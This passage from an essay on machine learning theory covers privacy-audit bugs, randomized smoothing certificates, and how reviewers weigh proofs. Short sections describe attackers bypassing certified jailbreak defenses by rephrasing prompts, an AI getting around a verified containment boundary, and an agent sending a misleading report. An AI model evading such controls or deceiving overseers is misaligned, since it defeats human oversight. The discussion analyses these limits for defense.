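The real ε was therefore above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. The cause was a bug in the code, which divided each example's gradient by the batch size before clipping it, then divided by the batch size again when calculating the noise. With batches of 4,096, this made the noise 4,096 times too small. Adding the correct amount made the model significantly less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues found no fault in the proof, and rechecking it would not have revealed the bug. Training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one GPU,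 would have been enough to reject the claimed value with 99% confidence.

Such bugs are common. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. They ran each program on two neighbouring datasets with the same random numbers, then looked for differences in parts of the computation that shouldn't depend on the data. One library removed outliers but then computed its result from the original data. Another ran two private procedures but counted the privacy loss from only one, and in a third, one setting reduced the noise to zero. The researchers stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so there may be more.

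The more bugs an audit would catch, the more reassuring a clean result is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some code has a serious bug. If an audit would catch 70% of such bugs and finds nothing, the chance drops to 7%. If it would catch only 5% of them, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 19%.

### Why measured and proved values differ

If there is no bug, the measured ε should be below the proved one, and sometimes it is far below. One possible reason is that the proof is loose, for instance because the accounting method overestimates the total privacy loss. Another is that the proof covers an observer who sees the model after every training step, while a real attacker may see only the final model or its answers. A third is that the auditor's attack was weak.

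The proved privacy bound for DP-SGD seems fairly tight. According to Modi and colleagues, audits often find a lower bound on privacy loss within 30% of the proved upper bound. The first audits to get this close let the attacker choose the canary's gradients directly, but later audits came close even in some settings where the attacker saw only the final model.

Audit results for language models have usually been much further from the proved values. Panda et al. (2025) audited language models without access to intermediate models or training extra models for comparison (*Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*). *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers audits of Pythia models.

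| Audit | Proved ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation Clipping (Tramèr and colleagues) | 0.21 | Above 2.79 |
| Language model (Panda et al.) | 4 | About 1 |
| Pythia-1B, smallest audit setting (*Natural Identifiers*) | 5 | 0.086 |
| DP-SGD with a filter (Modi and colleagues) | Same as without the filter | Near 0 |

The low values in the table may be due more to weak attacks than to the models themselves. Panda et al. detected 49.6% of their newly designed canaries on one small Qwen model at a 1% false positive rate, whereas the earlier method detected 4.2%. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that better canaries raised the measured lower limit severalfold in image classifiers. A developer who relied on the older audits would have been too confident in the models' privacy.

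The last row shows the problem most clearly. Modi and colleagues added a filter that discards suspicious examples during training, and proved that it doesn't increase ε. Standard audits then measured almost no privacy loss. They acknowledge that either the real loss is lower than the theory predicts or the field needs better audits. The canaries used in audits tend to be unusual examples, the kind such a filter removes, so a near-zero measurement shouldn't replace the proved value.

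Leakage can also be hard to see. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, looked for canaries in synthetic text written by a fine-tuned model. They trained a second model on that text and tested whether it assigned higher probability to the canaries than to similar unused ones. This worked better than searching the text for matching phrases, because a canary can leave a faint trace across a whole dataset, as a teacher's preference does in subliminal learning. Their main results are for models trained without differential privacy, which would have given the synthetic text the same guarantee as the model that wrote it.

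Audits can also overestimate ε. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) found that many auditors try several loss thresholds and report the highest resulting ε without correcting for that selection. If an auditor tried 20 independent attacks, each with a 5% chance of overestimating ε, at least one would do so 64% of the time. Thresholds applied to the same data aren't independent, so the real effect is smaller. Even so, uncorrected audits exceeded the proved limit up to four times as often as their stated confidence allowed, and correcting them lowered the reported values by 5% to 93%. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this error by choosing their threshold on separate models, which they then discarded.

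Two models with the same proved ε can also leak different amounts of training data. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) finds that when developers tune language models for usefulness at a fixed ε, measured privacy often gets worse. The proof holds for both models, but ε alone is a poor guide to which one is safer to release.

### Certifying a classifier's answer

An attacker can often make an image classifier give the wrong answer by changing the pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. Many defences worked only until someone found a better attack. Randomized smoothing instead gives a proof for each image, and the first such proof used inequalities from differential privacy.

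Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible version for this type of noise. The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Suppose that answer has probability p, and p is above 1/2. Then no change to the image can alter the result if its length is less than

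R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The length of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixels. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point that has a share p of the area under a standard bell curve to its left.

Of all classifiers that give the winning answer with probability p, the one an attacker could damage most has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. After a change of length d, this classifier's probability of giving the winning answer falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x. This stays above 1/2 as long as d is less than R. Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the proof needs no assumptions about the network.

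For example, if σ is 0.5 and 97.7% of noisy copies get the same label, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2 and R is about 1.0, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. In practice, p has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a cautious estimate of p, which left at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. This took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify all 50,000 images in the standard validation set at over 1,500 GPU-hours.

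A certificate shows that the classifier's answer won't change, but that answer may be wrong. Certified accuracy is therefore the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) raised certified accuracy by removing the noise with an image-generating model before classification and training the classifier on the cases where that model did worst.

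| Radius | Certified accuracy on ImageNet, 2019 (Cohen and colleagues) | Certified accuracy on ImageNet, 2025 (Hedayatnia and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

The 2025 figures are based on only 100 test images, so each could easily be off by several points. For comparison, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports 88.6% ordinary accuracy for a similar classifier without any defence. Smoothing was still among the best methods for this kind of certificate in October 2026, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026).

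### Changes outside the radius

A radius of 1.0 covers changing 1,000 pixel values by only 8 levels each, out of 255. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, counting three colours per pixel. Brightening all of them by one level, which nobody would notice, is a change of length √150,528 / 255, or about 1.5, which is outside the radius. A sticker that covers 30 by 30 pixels and changes each value by 100 levels has a length of about 20. The classifier might handle both changes well, but the theorem provides no evidence that it does.

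The theorem should make a reader almost certain that a correctly computed certificate holds within its radius, but only slightly more confident that a classifier will withstand real attackers, who can move the camera or put a sticker on a road sign. Even research that uses smoothing sometimes measures distance one way in the certificate and another way in the tests. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies a detector against changes of limited total length but tests it with attacks that limit only the largest change to any one feature. The paper calls this a consistency check, not a proof that the certificate covers those attacks.

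Text needs a different distance, such as the number of changed words. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) classifies many random subsets of a prompt's tokens as safe or harmful. If an attacker changes 5 words out of 100 and each subset contains 10, about 58% of subsets contain none of the changed words. The attack then can't change the majority label if at least 92% of subsets agreed on it beforehand. But if the attacker rewrites half the prompt, fewer than one subset in a thousand avoids the changes and the guarantee no longer holds, and most people who want a harmful answer are free to rephrase the whole request.

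Some certificates for language models also bring back assumptions about the model. The original proof for SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters characters in a prompt, assumed that an attack always fails once enough of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces "always" with a probability that developers estimate by experiment. This is more realistic, but an estimate from known attacks may be wrong for new ones.

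### Guarantees for general AI systems

When differential privacy and randomized smoothing enforce the assumptions of their theorems, the remaining doubts are whether the code is correct and whether the guaranteed property is the one people care about. Both doubts are greater for proposals to guarantee the safety of general AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), the best-known proposal, calls for a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Developers would have to provide such a guarantee for systems above some level of risk or capability.

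Some critics reply with impossibility theorems. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states its conclusion in its title, and *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the limits on verifying whether an AI complies with a policy are fundamental as well as practical. A classic argument shows why such limits exist. If a program does something harmful only when some computation finishes, the program is safe exactly when that computation never finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every computation.

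But a developer needs to certify only one system, not every safe one. A verifier can reject whatever it can't prove safe, just as smoothing gives no certificate for an image when the vote is too close. It will reject some safe systems, which may be expensive, but guarantees are still possible. DP-SGD avoids most of the difficulty because its designers made its privacy easy to prove.

Defining harm is a more serious problem. The definition of differential privacy uses only datasets, outputs and probabilities, so researchers can prove theorems about it directly. No comparable definition exists for manipulating voters or helping someone make a weapon. If a specification omits a kind of harm, a system can satisfy it and still cause that harm.

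The world model can fail too. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe to rely on. Suppose a model is right about 9,999 plans out of 10,000 but misses the harm in the last one. An AI that chose plans at random would rarely pick that plan, but one that searches for the best predicted result will pick it every time if the missed harm makes it look best. This objection is weaker for narrow systems, such as a controller for a chemical plant, where engineers have well-tested physical models.

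*Containment Verification* (2026) proposes a guarantee that doesn't depend on the AI's goals. Every action the AI takes in the outside world must pass through a boundary with formally verified rules. The guarantee fails if the AI can get around the boundary, for example through direct network access or a flaw in the operating system. The proof covers a mathematical model of the boundary rather than the Python code that runs. The paper describes a case in which the specification passes every check even though nothing monitors the relevant actions.

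Within those limits, the approach suits harms that people can define as forbidden actions. A boundary could stop an AI agent from sending email outside a company. The proof explicitly excludes truthfulness and manipulation, so the same agent could still send its manager a misleading report.

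## How reviewers treat proofs

The auditors of Backpropagation Clipping trained 200,000 models to test one privacy claim. But peer reviewers usually have only a few hours for a whole paper, and a proof is one of the few parts they can check without running anything. This makes it tempting to judge a theorem mainly by its proof.

Researchers have complained for decades about how reviewers treat proofs. In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman, reflecting on papers he had refereed for NeurIPS, wrote that the field would be better off with far fewer theorems and much more scientific inquiry. In his blog post *Precision is not accuracy*, the computer scientist John Langford wrote that when researchers don't know how to analyse a real learning problem, they analyse a slightly different one very precisely. He compared this to a gun that always hits the same spot, even if that spot has little to do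 with the target. He wrote that reviewers almost always prefer the more precise paper because precision is easier to check.

Langford also said that such theorems arise when authors want to prove that their algorithm works and keep adding assumptions until the proof goes through. A commenter on the post added that hard proofs impress reviewers more than easy ones. Reviewers for COLT, a conference on learning theory, had called the commenter's paper beautiful and its results interesting, but rejected it partly because the results seemed too easy to prove.

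One author's account of a rejection is weak evidence, since review decisions are partly luck. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites a NeurIPS experiment that found one committee would have rejected about 57% of the papers that another accepted.

Another commenter suggested that authors should have to apply each theorem to the most reasonable setting that meets all its assumptions. Doing this for the kernel theory of wide networks, for example, gives a sufficient width of tens of millions of units per layer. A reply objected that authors would need to find only one setting where the theorem works, which would encourage very specialized theorems. For papers that also contain experiments, a simple fix would be to require authors to apply the theorem to the setting of those experiments.

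### Mathiness

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) use "mathiness", a word borrowed from the economist Paul Romer, for papers that mix formal and informal claims without making clear how the two are related. Vague definitions can then hide problems in the theory, while the equations make weak arguments in the prose look deeper than they are.

Spurious theorems are common. They make experimental results look more authoritative but don't support the paper's main claim. Steinhardt gives an example from his own work, a discussion of random processes called "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had limited relevance to the learning algorithm he proposed. Lipton recalls that early in his PhD, an experienced postdoc told him his paper needed more equations. The postdoc didn't approve of this but thought it was how reviewing worked.

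The paper that introduced the Adam optimizer included a theorem about convergence on convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global one. But Adam was mainly used to train neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. Other researchers later showed that the proof was wrong. Developers kept using Adam because it worked well in experiments, which suggests that the theorem had never contributed much to their confidence in it.

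Loose wording can also make it hard to tell what anyone has proved. One paper cited a physics result about random functions for the claim that in high dimensions, all local minima probably have an error "very close to that of the global minimum". This could mean that the gap vanishes as the number of dimensions grows, or only that it is small for typical values. Lipton and Steinhardt thought it was partly the second, but couldn't be sure without a formal statement.

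"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" doesn't measure how common mathiness is, and it says that its account isn't meant to be balanced. Its examples come mainly from established researchers, to avoid singling out students. The paper shows that good researchers write spurious theorems, but not how often reviewers reward such theorems.

### Why theorems still belong in these papers

Papers without theorems can be just as vague. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, was originally said to work by reducing "internal covariate shift" (changes in the distribution of those signals during training). Lipton and Steinhardt point out that the original paper never specified how to measure the shift. Later work suggested that the explanation may be wrong, but by then another paper had repeated it as well known. A theorem about the shift would have needed a definition,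 which other researchers could have used to measure it.

Nakkiran and Belkin (2022) note in *Incentivizing Empirical Science in Machine Learning* that formalizing an intuition often reveals flaws in it. The 2018 debate theorem helped in this way by making its assumptions explicit.

An unrealistic theorem can also suggest a realistic experiment. In *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) calls the pattern that an idea predicts in real models its "signature". One of his examples starts from the theorem that if some linear classifier can get every training example right, gradient descent on a common type of loss gradually turns the weights toward the classifier with the widest margin (the distance between the boundary and the nearest example).

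Suppose each correctly classified example with score m adds e^(−m) to the loss. If two examples have scores of 1 and 3, the one nearer the boundary contributes 88% of their combined loss. If training triples the weights, the scores become 3 and 9, and the nearer example contributes 99.8%. As the classifier gets more confident, the nearest examples increasingly determine where the boundary moves.

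If the theorem about linear models extends to deep networks, the margin, adjusted for the size of the weights, should keep growing after training error reaches zero. Researchers tested this in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and found that it did. This result deserves more weight than the linear theorem alone, because the margin could have stopped growing once the network classified every training example correctly.

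His example from the neural tangent kernel is less convincing. The theory predicts that a wide network follows its linear approximation early in training. Lee and colleagues' experiments showed this, but under conditions that favoured the theory. A predicted pattern is good evidence only if researchers look for it where the theory might fail. Diaz-Rodriguez asks for such tests, and for controls where the pattern should be absent.

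### Does mathematics sway readers?

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether mathematics makes research look better. He used an online labour market to recruit 200 American adults who had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each read two real abstracts, one about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and one about how a criminal record affects job prospects, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

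One of the two abstracts, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The sentence gave an equation for "sequential effects", which neither abstract otherwise mentioned. Adding this sentence raised the average rating by 4.7 points.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average effect of the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
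| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 points |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 points |

The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

The experiment is very weak evidence about machine learning reviewers. Most reviewers would belong in the first row, where the equation made no clear difference, although with 69 people a true effect of up to about 3 points is plausible. Participants earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work, 88% had a master's degree rather than a PhD, and they read abstracts instead of papers. The equation was also nonsense, which someone trained in mathematics can recognize. Lipton and Steinhardt worry about theorems that make sense but don't support the main claim, a problem that a trained reader could easily miss.

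A better experiment would take real submissions that combine a theorem with experiments and make three versions of each: one without a theorem, one with a relevant theorem, and one with a correct theorem that is irrelevant to the main claim. Each reviewer would get one version at random. If the irrelevant theorem raised scores, authors would have a reason to include irrelevant theorems.

Conference records are harder to interpret because papers with theorems also differ from other papers in topic, authors and reviewers. A higher acceptance rate therefore wouldn't show that the theorems caused it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchStudio-Idea*, sorted 1,947 papers from three major conferences by research strategy and found that rejected papers followed the same broad strategies as successful ones. This suggests that reviewers respond to more than the type of contribution, but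 it doesn't test the effect of adding a theorem.

### What review forms ask

Reviewers are more likely to examine a theorem's assumptions if their instructions tell them to. ICML (2025), another of the largest machine learning conferences, asked on its reviewer form which proofs the reviewer had checked, but did not ask about assumptions. ICML (2026) asked whether the proofs were correct and "based on reasonable assumptions". AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, asks whether assumptions, proofs and derivations are correct. ICLR, a major deep learning conference, tells reviewers to determine whether a paper's theoretical and empirical results are correct.

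NeurIPS also has a checklist that authors must submit with their paper.

| Document | Question about proofs | Question about assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| ICML reviewer form, 2025 | Which ones did you check? | None |
| ICML reviewer form, 2026 | Are they correct? | Are they reasonable? |
| AISTATS reviewer form | Are they correct? | Are they correct? |
| NeurIPS theory guidelines, 2026 | Are they correct? (the main criterion) | Are they appropriate, given the novelty of the result and the norms of the literature? |
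| NeurIPS author checklist, 2026 | Are they complete? | Does the paper state them all, and how might they fail in practice? |

The ICML forms and the NeurIPS documents don't tell anyone to check whether a theorem's assumptions hold in the paper's own experiments. The NeurIPS checklist comes closest, because its "Limitations" item encourages authors to say how robust their results are to violated assumptions and to reflect on how violations might occur in practice. But authors can do this in a paragraph of general caveats, without measuring anything.

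Asking reviewers whether an assumption is "reasonable" is better than not asking, but the word is ambiguous. A reviewer might well accept the descent lemma's limit on curvature after comparing it with the literature, but would reject it after comparing it with Cohen and colleagues' measurements.

A more useful checklist item would require authors to state, for each assumption, whether it held in their experiments and how they know. Authors can often check this with little effort, for example by tracking the curvature, comparing the kernel before and after training, or testing whether a model is calibrated. Nobody can verify that a large model's policy is optimal, but authors could acknowledge this next to the theorem.

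Both conferences ask reviewers whether claims are well supported, "e.g., by theoretical analysis or experimental results". Accepting either kind of support makes sense for a paper that claims only to have proved something, and NeurIPS is right to tell reviewers not to penalize theory papers for lacking experiments. Accepting either is risky when a claim is about trained models, because reviewers might treat a theorem about an idealized model as enough support. The first item on the NeurIPS checklist partly addresses this by requiring claims to match how far the results can be expected to generalize.

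Reviewers don't fully check whether proofs are correct. NeurIPS doesn't expect them to verify every line. ICML has reviewers rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or lower can mean that they didn't check the mathematics carefully. A published theorem may therefore have been checked less than readers assume. This matters most for long and novel proofs such as the one for prover-estimator debate, whose first version contained an error.

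### Proposals for reform

Nakkiran and Belkin blame part of the problem on how conferences treat experiments. They say reviewers often ask for "theoretical justification" even when a paper's experiments are a sufficient contribution. Authors can satisfy this request with a spurious theorem. Nakkiran and Belkin describe the problem as folklore in the field and offer little systematic evidence for it, but they do note that recent calls for papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR had no subject area for scientific work without theorems.

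They argue that experiments can address questions that proofs can't. Trained networks are often too complicated to analyse, and some of the objects involved have no definition. For instance, nobody can state a theorem about all natural photographs, because nobody can say precisely which distribution they come from. An experimenter can still test a method on several collections of photographs.

Nakkiran and Belkin propose a subject area for experimental science, a best-paper award and guidelines for reviewers. Under the guidelines, reviewers would judge only the claims a paper makes, so they couldn't fault a surprising experiment for lacking a theoretical explanation. A result would count as surprising if a reasonable fraction of experts, closer to 20% than 99%, would have predicted it wrongly. By this standard, the subliminal learning experiments would probably have deserved publication without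 their theorem.

Conferences have adopted little of this. In 2026 NeurIPS lets authors label a paper as theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, or negative results. A paper whose experiments improve understanding but fit none of these categories goes under "general", along with most other submissions. The general guidelines recognize unique experimental approaches and conclusions, so in principle such papers have a fair chance.

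Diaz-Rodriguez wants reviewers to change what they reward in theory as well as in experiments. He thinks they often treat complexity as a sign of depth, which he calls the "complexity premium". He advises them to judge whether an idea is clear, limited in scope and possible to contradict, separately from how sophisticated its mathematics is. He also advises them not to demand a complete formal treatment of a mostly empirical contribution.

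Reviewers need to ask whether a theory's predicted result occurred and which other ideas predict the same result. With μP, for example, a reviewer who asked only whether learning rates transferred would have accepted the theory's explanation too easily.

Some reviewers already look for assumption gaps without a prompt. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ActReview*, collected about 40,000 criticisms, with the authors' replies, from reviews of 15,819 papers at ICLR, NeurIPS and EMNLP, a language-processing conference. They sorted the criticisms into 17 types, three of which concern theory:

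- The paper lacks theoretical justification, such as a proof or guarantee.
- The theory relies on assumptions that are unrealistic, too strong or false in practice.
- The theory and the experiments don't match.

One reviewer noted that the authors had trained neural networks with a loss that earlier researchers had derived for linear models. Nothing guaranteed that minimizing it would have the intended effect in a nonlinear network. Asking about the paper's own experiments would encourage this kind of criticism.

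The first type of criticism, asking for theoretical justification, can work against the other two. Authors who need a proof quickly tend to choose assumptions that make it easy, and these are often the least realistic. A reviewer who asks for theoretical justification should therefore say which claim needs it and which assumptions the theorem would need to be relevant.

### Proofs that machines write and check

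AI can now supply the proofs that reviewers ask for, including very hard ones. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on November 20, 2026. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any referee could read, yet the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

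A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis settles the question, because the conjecture is a statement about mathematics. If Lean has checked the proof, people only need to confirm that the statement in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, which is short and uses well-established definitions. A theorem in a safety paper might rely on new definitions of "honest" or "safe". Lean can verify that the conclusion follows from these definitions, but people have to decide whether the definitions describe what they care about in a trained model.

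Lean also accepts proofs of theorems whose assumptions contradict one another. Any conclusion follows from such assumptions, so the theorem establishes nothing. Reviewers can guard against this by asking for an example that meets every assumption, much as the commenter on Langford's post suggested.

Formal checking makes hidden assumptions harder to overlook, since the proof fails unless the author states every assumption it needs. AI could also help authors find assumptions they can weaken or drop. But AI also makes the habit that Langford described much easier, because a system can try hundreds of combinations of assumptions until one yields a proof. The resulting theorem would be correct but might not apply to any model that anyone trains.

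A theorem is also weaker evidence that authors understand their method when careless authors can produce one almost as easily as careful authors can. As an invented example, suppose half of all submissions come from authors who understand their method well. If 60% of these authors include a theorem and only 20% of the others do, seeing a theorem raises the chance that the authors understand their method from 50% to 75%. If AI raises the two shares to 90% and 80%, seeing a theorem raises the chance only to 53%.

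AI systems can already write whole theory papers. *ReasFlow* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that wrote five applied mathematics papers from short prompts and a few key references. In one paper, the system designed a distributed version of the Muon optimizer with a better proven convergence rate than earlier human designs. That rate depends on the theorem's assumptions, so experiments are still needed to test whether the method trains language models faster.

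The proofs are in ordinary mathematical prose, and the system checks them itself before a person reads them. He and colleagues acknowledge that verifying such proofs at scale is hard, and that reviewers of a theory paper must also judge whether its assumptions are reasonable. They relied on AI reviewers to score the papers, and Gemini 3 Pro consistently gave perfect scores. Such scores don't distinguish papers whose theorems matter in practice from those whose theorems are merely correct.

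Conferences are starting to allow AI in reviewing. ICML banned it in 2025, and in 2026 assigned each reviewer a policy on its use. When Zhu, Xiong and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model, review 1,441 conference papers, it gave weaker papers higher ratings than human reviewers had. It focused more than people did on empirical rigour and technical implementation, and less on novelty and clarity. Stronger models may behave differently, and these results don't show how either kind of reviewer treats an irrelevant theorem. Conferences could run the experiment with three versions of each paper on AI reviewers before relying on them to review theory, and it would cost far less than running it with people.
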